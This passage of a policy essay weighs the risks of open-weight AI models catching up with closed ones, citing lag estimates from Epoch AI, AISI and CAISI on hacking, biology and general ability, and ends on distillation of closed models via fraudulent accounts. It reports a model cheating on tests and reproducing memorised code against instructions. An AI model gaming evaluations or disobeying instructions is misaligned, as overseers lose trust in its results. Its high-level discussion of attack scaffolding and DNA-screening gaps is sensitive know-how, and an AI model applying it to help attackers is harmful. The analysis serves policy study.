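Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe Mythos as in some ways an easy case. Companies that control important software, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used a private version to find and patch flaws, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure take far longer. Having a better model may not help much either. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

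The usual reply is to start preparing before the dangerous model exists. Toner thought the preparation period for one biological threat, AI that helps novices make known pathogens, had already begun when she wrote. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Governments can therefore tighten controls on those steps now, and the controls also work against attackers who use no AI. Leicht and Phillips-Robins likewise want screening of DNA orders, surveillance for new pathogens and stocks of protective equipment in place ahead of time.

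Screening is the weakest of these. According to an article at Lawfare, it compares orders with known pathogens, but AI models trained on proteins can generate new proteins that match nothing on record. Well-resourced attackers can also buy a benchtop machine and make the DNA themselves. Screening is therefore more effective against novices using known pathogens than against experts using new ones. Masks and disease surveillance are less limited in this way because they can work even when the pathogen is new.

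If a defence takes three years to build, a six-month lag covers only a sixth of that time. Correcting a closed model then adds little unless preparations are so far along that the extra months might be enough to finish them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that in fields where attackers have a large advantage, such as biotechnology, governments may still have to restrict the spread of a capability. But the cost of training is falling in biology too, so the restrictions would have to become more intrusive each year to have the same effect. Toner does not claim to have solved this, and writes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances".

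## The view that fast catch-up by open models does little damage

Toner and the advocates of control both expect things to get worse when open models catch up with closed ones. A third group expects little change, or even some improvement. If they are right, losing the ability to patch or withdraw a capability matters less than it seems, because there is less harm to undo.

People who hold this view argue that attackers gain less from a new open-weight model than others fear, and that defenders gain from it too. If such a model enabled ten units of harm a month and helped defenders prevent seven, recalling every copy, if that were possible, would reduce harm by three units a month rather than ten. If it helped them prevent twelve, a recall would increase harm by two units a month. Nobody has measured how much harm such a model enables or how much it helps defenders prevent.

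### Lambert's claim and his revision of it

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made an unusually bold version of the claim in early October 2026. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He thought a leak would have led to more break-ins and been bad for society, but he expected it to speed up an existing trend rather than cause a step change in risk.

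His evidence was GLM-5.3. He thought it had crossed the threshold that made Mythos alarming, yet more than a month after its weights came out there was little public sign that much had changed. In *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language account of the post, Blanco (2026) reports a further argument, that most known attacks are publicly attributed to closed models. This is weak support, because most of the public information comes from closed developers' own usage logs.

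He made a better argument in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, about the cost of running a very large model. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters and would need around 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. A state agency or a successful criminal gang could afford that, but a bored teenager could not. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth of the parameters he guessed for Mythos, so more people can run it. If even GLM-5.3 did little damage, Mythos might have done less because it costs more to run.

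On 30 October, after researchers had disclosed a wave of critical software flaws, he returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by the passage but was "nervous about it". He now doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive change he expected in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

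He still held that there had been no step change. So far the trouble had mostly affected companies that run large digital products, and public infrastructure had kept working. He also stressed that a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on the Firefox browser, for instance, but a real attacker would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website.

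The revision makes the claim more honest but harder to test. In early October, Lambert had challenged his opponents' prediction of harms on an unprecedented scale, which he called falsifiable. He now allows for a good deal of expensive disruption himself, and has not said how much would prove him wrong.

### How much a quiet month proves

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that publishing a model like GLM-5.3 will lead to a catastrophic attack. If it does, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that the attack will happen and become public within five weeks. After five quiet weeks, they should lower their estimate only to about 44 per cent (0.4 ÷ 0.9). If the chance of the attack happening and becoming public within a year is 80 per cent, a quiet year should lower their estimate from 50 to about 17 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how much the length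 of the wait matters.

Most attacks may not show up early, because criminals need time to learn a new tool and intruders may stay hidden for months. Blanco points out that even when a victim reports an attack, investigators may not be able to tell which model the attacker used. According to Blanco, Lambert admitted that he had much to learn about cybersecurity and that it would take years to know the true answer.

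The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interpreted the same quiet period differently. In *AI #192*, he observed that security testers and well-meaning researchers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, and concluded that "we are playing on borrowed time". A lack of everyday losses is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* notes that the cybersecurity community has no culture of modelling catastrophic risks, and that markets are bad at pricing them. The insurance market Lloyd's stopped covering severe state-backed cyberattacks in 2022.

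The quiet after GLM-5.3 may also understate the damage an open-weight Mythos would have done in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos to find and repair flaws. An attacker with Mythos in April would have faced software that nobody had checked in this way. Lambert asked that month how much people could clean up with months of private access to such a model. If they could clean up a lot, the quiet after GLM-5.3 is partly a result of the restriction he thinks mattered little.

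His April article is also more favorable to restriction than his October one. In it, he calls a delay of 6 to 18 months before open models reproduce a capability "a total blessing". GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview, which is shorter than that range.

### Tools for defenders who are not on the list

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, and most people who maintain the world's software did not get access. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers should not control those tools. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work.

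Z.ai sells a rival product, so this argument suits it. It also planned to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, which is hard to reconcile with giving everybody the weights. But the need it describes is real. An unpaid volunteer may maintain code that thousands of companies use, yet is unlikely to be on a closed developer's list of trusted partners.

Supporters of open models often cite the break-in at Hugging Face, where the company turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help analyse the attack. Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *when guardrails go wrong*, calls this a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. CEPA's *cybersecurity lets not tie defenders hands* concludes more broadly that AI defence matches AI attack unless safety guardrails get in the way.

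Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to understand an attack that had already succeeded, and it was good enough for that. The case shows that it is useful to have a capable open model available, but it doesn't show that defenders would gain more than attackers from one as strong as Mythos. The developer of a closed model could also solve the problem by approving incident responders in advance.

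Joshua Saxe goes further in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), arguing that closed developers should make their best cyber capabilities widely available and watch for abuse. Many more defenders would then have those capabilities, and the developer could still ban an attacker or withdraw the model. He also wants American companies to publish more open weights. Supporters of openness reply that closed developers would still decide who counts as a defender. The Stimson Center similarly warns that gated releases may concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies.

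### Whether defenders adopt the tools in time

Saxe puts the crux well when he says that what matters is who adopts the new capabilities, in what way and how fast. He gives several reasons to bet on defenders:

- There are far more of them, and they have far more computing power.
- They control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it.
- Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so AI gives them less that is new. Defenders are losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt it.
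- AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for several years, and attackers have not completely changed how they work.

The evidence on the speed of repairs is less encouraging. AI has made flaws cheap to find. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*, which takes the optimistic side, reports that a Microsoft tool needed about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. But somebody still has to install the repair on every affected machine, and the same editorial cites a study in which companies fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Many organisations still take 30 to 60 days to fix critical flaws.

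Attackers have not yet made much use of this delay. Google's security researchers found that disclosures of new flaws roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, and that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of those flaws. This is the optimists' best evidence, but it covers the months before GLM-5.3 could be downloaded.

Averages also don't show who is exposed. *The dual use gap*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an attacker can try the same method on many weak targets, whereas a defence has to work in each organisation's own messy systems. A bank may patch within a day while a town council with one IT worker takes months. Free weights save the council a licence fee, but it still lacks someone who can run the model and act on what it finds.

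Models that find bugs don't protect people from attacks that exploit no software flaw, such as romance scams. Saxe expects criminals to fine-tune open-weight models to carry on long fraudulent relationships with their victims, with hardly any human supervision.

Lambert responds to the general worry by saying that people are good at muddling through. He took a report that emergency response teams were under strain in October as a sign that the system was working. This is plausible if attacks arrive one at a time, since each gives defenders a reason to hurry, but less reassuring if many arrive at once.

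### Why some users want a model nobody can withdraw

Nobody can take downloaded weights away from a hospital, a security company or an attacker. Some users choose open models for this reason.

In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain why their security company, Hacktron, wants an alternative to closed models. A government may restrict exports of a closed model, a risk that is no longer remote since customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The developer may also add safeguards that interfere with legitimate work. The three worry more about hidden safeguards than about outright refusals, which are easy to notice. A hidden safeguard makes the model worse at a task, and customers see its results decline without knowing why.

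A company that holds a model's weights can test the model once and know that the same model will be there next year. It can also keep its data on its own machines, so it does not have to rely on a provider's promise of privacy. Open models can also save money. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models.

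But permanence also has drawbacks for the holder, because the copy never improves by itself and its faults remain until the holder installs another version. A company that rents access to an open model can lose that service, though it can switch to another host that runs the same weights.

More importantly, the permanence of open models is a reason to have good ones, but not a reason to have them soon. A security team that fears losing its closed model could keep a year-old open model as a backup. The objection is that an old backup may miss flaws that an attacker using a current model would find. Pedhapati and colleagues offer some evidence. They used the same software to run eight models on Fider, a small web application, and counted how many of 15 recently repaired flaws each model rediscovered, seven of which were of high or critical severity.

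| Model | Weights | Flaws found (of 15) | Serious flaws found (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Open | 6 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open | 3 | 2 |

Every open model missed one critical flaw that let an attacker take over an account without logging in. The best open model still found six of the seven serious flaws, the same number as two of the closed models, so it would be a useful backup. Claude Opus 4.8 did surprisingly badly, and the testers suspect the cause was either its safeguards or a tendency to reject its own correct findings after further reasoning. The test was narrow, covering one small application, and Hacktron sells the software that ran the models.

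### The case against precaution

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to open models lagging behind closed ones. When the essay appeared in August, OpenAI had just published an open-weight model weaker than its closed GPT-5, and Meta had suggested that it might keep its most advanced models closed. The essay warns that if keeping the best models closed becomes the norm, everyone will have to rent the best AI from a handful of companies, which it calls "digital feudalism".

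It proposes that governments permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when evidence makes them confident that it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Many others can also help reduce the risk. Banks can block payments, security companies can repair flaws, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can check their customers.

The essay concedes that an open model may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a danger after release, which is a problem for its standard of evidence. A government can wait for evidence that a closed model is harmful and then act, but the same evidence about an open model would come too late to withdraw it. It therefore makes sense to accept a weaker standard of proof when a release can't be undone. The essay partly answers this by accepting that governments could require outside testing before release and have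 the results shared with public institutes. That would produce evidence in time, at least for dangers that testers know to look for.

The essay's factual claims have held up less well. In 2025 it said that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That is no longer true of hacking, as even Lambert accepts that an open-weight model has reached Mythos's level. The essay's standard might now justify some restrictions that its authors did not expect.

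### Biology may not work the same way

Nearly all the evidence for this view comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw, so the same model can help both at the same time. In biology, a model that helps somebody make a pathogen does not also give defenders a vaccine. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter screening of DNA orders instead, but a quiet autumn after GLM-5.3's release is almost no evidence of whether screening would work.

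Lambert's April article reasonably replies that fears about open models should stay specific. Governments could monitor dangerous skills in narrow fields, and regulate them if necessary, without banning open models in general. AI Frontiers adds that developers can remove hazardous material from the training data. If this works, a company could publish a model that is excellent at code and poor at virology. If it fails, the published weights contain both skills, and a company that judged the hacking risk correctly but misjudged the biology risk can't withdraw only the biology skill.

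Removing hazardous material also requires knowing in advance what is hazardous. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz expects AI to gain abilities nobody had considered, and thinks some could have terrifying consequences, especially if American closed models did not have a large lead.

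## How far open-weight models trail, and on which capabilities

All three views depend on how quickly open models catch up, and recent estimates range from three to about eight months. Much of the spread comes from how people measure the lag and which skills they test.

### Subtracting release dates

To estimate a lag, testers give the same tasks to an open model and to older closed models. They find the earliest closed model with about the same score and subtract its release date from the open model's. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. AISI found that it did about as well on a set of short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. The lag on these tasks was 131 days.

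The measured lag also depends on what testers count as the same score and when they start counting. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 points on Epoch AI's general index, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Kimi K2.6 was more than eight months behind if the count starts with the release of GPT-5, which it overtook, but five months behind if it starts with Gemini 3 Pro, which it did not match.

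The eight-month figure is how long GPT-5 had been out when Kimi K2.6 overtook it. A developer needs this kind of figure, which is L in the earlier formula, to estimate how long it can still withdraw a capability. The five-month figure is how out of date a new open model is, which is more useful to a customer choosing between open and closed models.

### General ability

Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI used it to measure how long open models had taken to reach each score that closed models had already reached. The lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model for about seven weeks.

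Epoch AI's next estimate, in May 2026, used a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. That date was four months earlier on average. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

The result depends heavily on what "clearly better" means. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it instead required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag rose to six months.

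Open models were also 8 points behind on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At OpenAI's pace, closing it would take about twice the headline four months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combines test results in another way. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a statistical model that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

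p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 models from 15 sets of tests. Its estimates put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the scale in CAISI's charts, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. An extra 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, which raises that chance to about 91 per cent.

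In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) had estimated that another open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. Both lags are longer than the four months Epoch found, but CAISI evaluated individual models, and one of them may have been further behind.

### Hacking

AISI's short tasks test skills such as finding flaws in websites, breaking codes and working out what a program does without its source code. Of the 70 tasks, 18 need only a general technical background and eight need an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, though eight tasks is a small sample for comparing models at expert level.

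A real intruder has to combine many such skills. To test this, AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where the attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so it trailed by just under seven months on this test.

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at hacking. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's range.

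AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real attack would be harder for every model, and the gap between open and closed models might be larger or smaller.

CAISI found a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on hacking, the same lag AISI found on its short tasks. The agreement is useful because the institutes used different tests. CAISI's tests included building attacks on V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites, and solving puzzles from a hacking competition site.

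The latest estimate, by Barry, is that GLM-5.3 trails closed models by six to seven months on Epoch's cyber index. According to Epoch AI, the index combines about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build an attack once it knows of a flaw. A model that finds flaws well but exploits them poorly would score low, even though some attackers might find it useful.

In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A later closed model may be a closer match, so that gap is probably an upper limit on how far GLM-5.3 trails.

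| Source and date | Skill | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average since January 2023 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
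| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

Corrections prevent more harm if open models trail by seven months rather than four. In the formula's example, where discovery takes two months and correction half a month, the developer can prevent 3.1 months' worth of harm in a year with a four-month lag and 5.5 months' worth with a seven-month lag.

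### Why one lag shrank while the other grew

AISI's estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch's general estimate rose from 3 months to 4 over roughly the same period.

The increase in Epoch's estimate of the lag may not be real. Four months is well inside the confidence interval of the earlier estimate, and Epoch changed its method between the two. The earlier average also goes back to 2023 and includes the weeks in 2024 when the lag was zero, which lowers the average.

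AISI's decrease is larger, but it comes from a few models, and the 2025 figures come from internal tests. Still, hacking could plausibly differ from general ability because it depends heavily on writing code and working through long tasks with software tools, and Chinese developers have concentrated on both. CAISI's results fit this explanation, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind on hacking and six months overall.

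Epoch's estimate for GLM-5.3 seems to contradict it, because a lag of six to seven months on hacking is longer than the four months on Epoch's general index. Part of the reason may be Claude Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared in April. After a jump like that, an open model can improve a lot and testers will still have to match it with a closed model from before the jump. The measured lag therefore stays long until an open model makes a similar jump.

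AISI had cautioned in July that its comparisons, which used closed models from February 2026 or earlier, did not predict whether open models would reproduce the April jumps. It planned to run the same tests on Kimi K3 once Moonshot published the weights.

GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview on some hacking skills. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the model built complete attacks on V8 in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The lag on this skill was less than five months, compared with six to seven on the wider index.

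### What an average hides

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the gap varies from one test to another. The figures are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on V8 | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private test) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing reported software bugs (public test) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
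| Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition maths | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

Open-weight models have almost caught up on competition maths, but on attacks against V8, GLM-5.2 scored little more than a third as much as Mythos Preview. A general index averages these results, so it overstates an open model's ability at its weakest skills. In these results, hacking is one of those skills, and it is also one of the main reasons a developer might want to withdraw a model.

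Open models were about seven months behind on a test in which models judge photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Developers are unlikely to withdraw a model over this skill, but the result is another sign that a four-month lag is not typical of every skill.

The lag also depends on what hardware the user has. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. Someone who wants to misuse a model but has only a gaming computer may therefore have to wait several months longer than someone who can rent servers in a data centre.

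### How little is known about biology

There is hardly any evidence on how far open models trail in biology. AISI's estimates cover only hacking, and AISI warns against applying them to anything else. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that readily gave detailed but useless instructions would also look dangerous on this test.

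The two science tests in the table don't help much either. They mix some biology with physics and chemistry, and neither measures whether a model can guide somebody through laboratory work. GLM-5.2 is within five percentage points of GPT-5.5 on both.

The nearest thing to a direct comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that tested GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays a TechCrunch report that the model was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology. It is unclear from this phrase whether GLM-5.2 equalled those two closed models, which came out two months before it, or was only as good as closed models from a few months before them. Its lag would be two months in the first case and perhaps five or six in the second.

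GLM-5.2 also did not refuse any of SaferAI's biology tasks. Refusals can lower a closed model's score, as on SecureBio's index, and make the gap look smaller than it is. CAISI avoided part of this problem in its hacking tests by using versions of the strongest closed models without their outer filters. A fair comparison in biology would need such versions too.

The four-to-seven-month lag measured for open-weight models in hacking may not apply to biology. A developer that withdrew a closed model because of its biological skills would not know whether the withdrawal had kept those skills out of reach for a month or for two years.

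### Reasons the true lag may be longer

Closed developers keep some models unreleased for commercial or safety reasons, and Epoch AI notes that its index misses those models. Their technical lead over open models may therefore be longer than the measured one. This has limited bearing on the value of being able to patch or withdraw a model, because outsiders can't misuse an unreleased model unless they steal it. Developers can still use unreleased models as an early warning of what open models will later be able to do.

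Open models may also do better on tests than in ordinary use. Epoch says they tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, possibly because open-model developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. CAISI's two programming tests fit this pattern. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six percentage points on the public test and by 36 on the private one.

The public test somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because all the strong models score near the top. But Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would imply a lag of about two months, whereas CAISI found it significantly weaker on the private test than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

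Models can also answer from memory. Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, which a model can do by comparing the altered code with a memorised original. Help Net Security reports that code GLM-5.3 had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful attempts Irregular examined. In another test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to.

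Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so memorisation does not necessarily favour open models. But an open model is usually newer than the closed model that testers match it with, so its training data may include more discussion of recent flaws and their fixes. If so, part of its apparent progress comes from answers in its training data.

### Reasons the true lag may be shorter

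AISI did not look for the prompts or settings that would make the open models perform best, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate what these models can do. An attacker who works with one model for months has more time to find what makes it perform well.

The lower prices of open models also let an attacker make more attempts for the same money. AISI found that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 44 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

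If a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each independent attempt, it has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 44 attempts (1 − 0.95^44). AISI compared models with the same number of attempts, so its tests do not show the advantage of making more. Repeated attempts are most useful when failures have no consequences, as when an attacker searches for flaws in their own copy of some software. Against a live network, 43 failures would probably alert the defenders.

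These errors bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody has measured by how much. For hacking, a developer would be prudent to plan for a lag of about four months and not count on a longer one, because acting too late is usually worse than acting too early.

### Capabilities that may already be in published weights

As Kapoor points out, people can improve a published model without a large training run, which also affects the lag. An open model may have a capability that nobody has seen yet but that the right prompt or software would bring out.

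Even small changes to a prompt can affect a model's scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on maths using a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. The prompt contained no mathematics, so the ability behind the higher scores must have been in the weights.

In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble keeping track of a long plan. If it had trouble keeping track, an attacker might get further by writing a program that records what the model has done, divides the attack into short tasks and gives the model one task at a time. Such a program would help much less if the model lacked the skill.

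The security company Semgrep tested whether AI could find places where a website fails to check permission and shows a user somebody else's records. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports an F1 score of about 39 per cent for GLM-5.2 and 32 to 37 per cent for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. F1 combines the share of reported flaws that are real with the share of real flaws found. A system that finds 32 per cent of the real flaws and is right in half of its reports scores 39 per cent.

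Claude Code is a closed model inside a program that determines which files to read and what to do next, so the result compares two combinations of model and software. A different program could have reversed the order. The result covers only one type of flaw, but it shows that an open model can already be good enough for a particular security task while trailing by months on a general index. Axios reports that another company, Graphistry, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks.

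Further training can bring out more of a model's ability than a prompt can. Developers usually train a base model on a huge amount of text and code, then have it practise particular tasks in a shorter stage called post-training. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and was much better at hacking. In an Anthropic test that Kumari describes, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not done so in any.

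If Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model more post-training, a well-equipped group could have done something similar with the public weights. If Z.ai trained a new base model, the improvement is much weaker evidence of what the old one could have been trained to do. In either case, the group would need suitable training exercises, skilled engineers and many chips. A state agency might have all of these, but most criminals would have to wait for Z.ai to do the training.

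Latent capabilities make corrections to closed models less useful, because open models may already have the same capabilities by the time anyone notices the danger. Toner gives the example of a new technique that improves models already in circulation. A closed developer could block the technique on its own service the same day, but attackers could immediately use it with an open model released months earlier. The usual tests would still show open models several months behind, because they were run without the new technique.

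Better prompts and tools are more likely to close a small gap than a large one, so an open model may still lack some of a closed model's capabilities. A better prompt added 5 to 10 per cent to GLM-5.2's maths scores, but its score for attacks on V8 would have had to rise by more than 150 per cent to match Mythos Preview's.

When the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous capability in it, the developer can try the same prompts and tools on the best open models to see whether they have it too before deciding what to do. If they all fail, restricting or withdrawing the closed model probably gains some time. If one succeeds, open models have already caught up on that capability, and the developer should warn defenders immediately.

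## How distillation from a closed model's outputs affects the lag

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, may help open developers catch up faster. If a developer withdraws its closed model, companies that saved the model's outputs still have them.

### How one model learns from another

People now use "distillation" to mean training a "student" model to predict the written output of a stronger "teacher" model, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* The word first referred to a narrower technique, from 2015, in which the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token before picking one. Outside customers can't do this with a closed model because the service doesn't give them those probabilities.

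For each token y in that output, the student's penalty is −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the student assigned to the token. The penalty is 2.3 if that probability was 10 per cent and 0.1 if it was 90 per cent. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty, so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

A developer that wants to teach its model a new skill in this way would work roughly as follows:

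1. It prepares a large set of prompts that exercise the skill.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out wrong or badly written answers.
4. It trains the student to predict the rest.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as maths and code.

The teacher's reasoning is more useful to the student than its final answer because it shows how the teacher divided up the problem and corrected its mistakes. But even good reasoning data does not replace reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, likewise considers distilled data mostly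 a starting point and credits reinforcement learning with the major gains in ability.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) reported discouraging early results from fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's style much better than its abilities. Human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests found little or no improvement on tasks that the collected answers did not cover.

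DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives their scores, in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition maths) | MATH (school maths) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
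| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on school maths but did little better on graduate science than the 25 per cent it could get by guessing. Methods for solving a familiar type of problem seem to transfer well, even to a small model, but broad knowledge transfers less well. DeepSeek also had an advantage over an outsider because it owned the teacher and could save all of its reasoning.

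### What American companies say Chinese developers did

OpenAI began complaining privately about DeepSeek soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and had found new ways to evade OpenAI's defences.

Anthropic published figures later that month. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. In June, Anthropic attributed a larger campaign, with almost 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US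 Frontier Models*, published by a US think tank, brings the figures together:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

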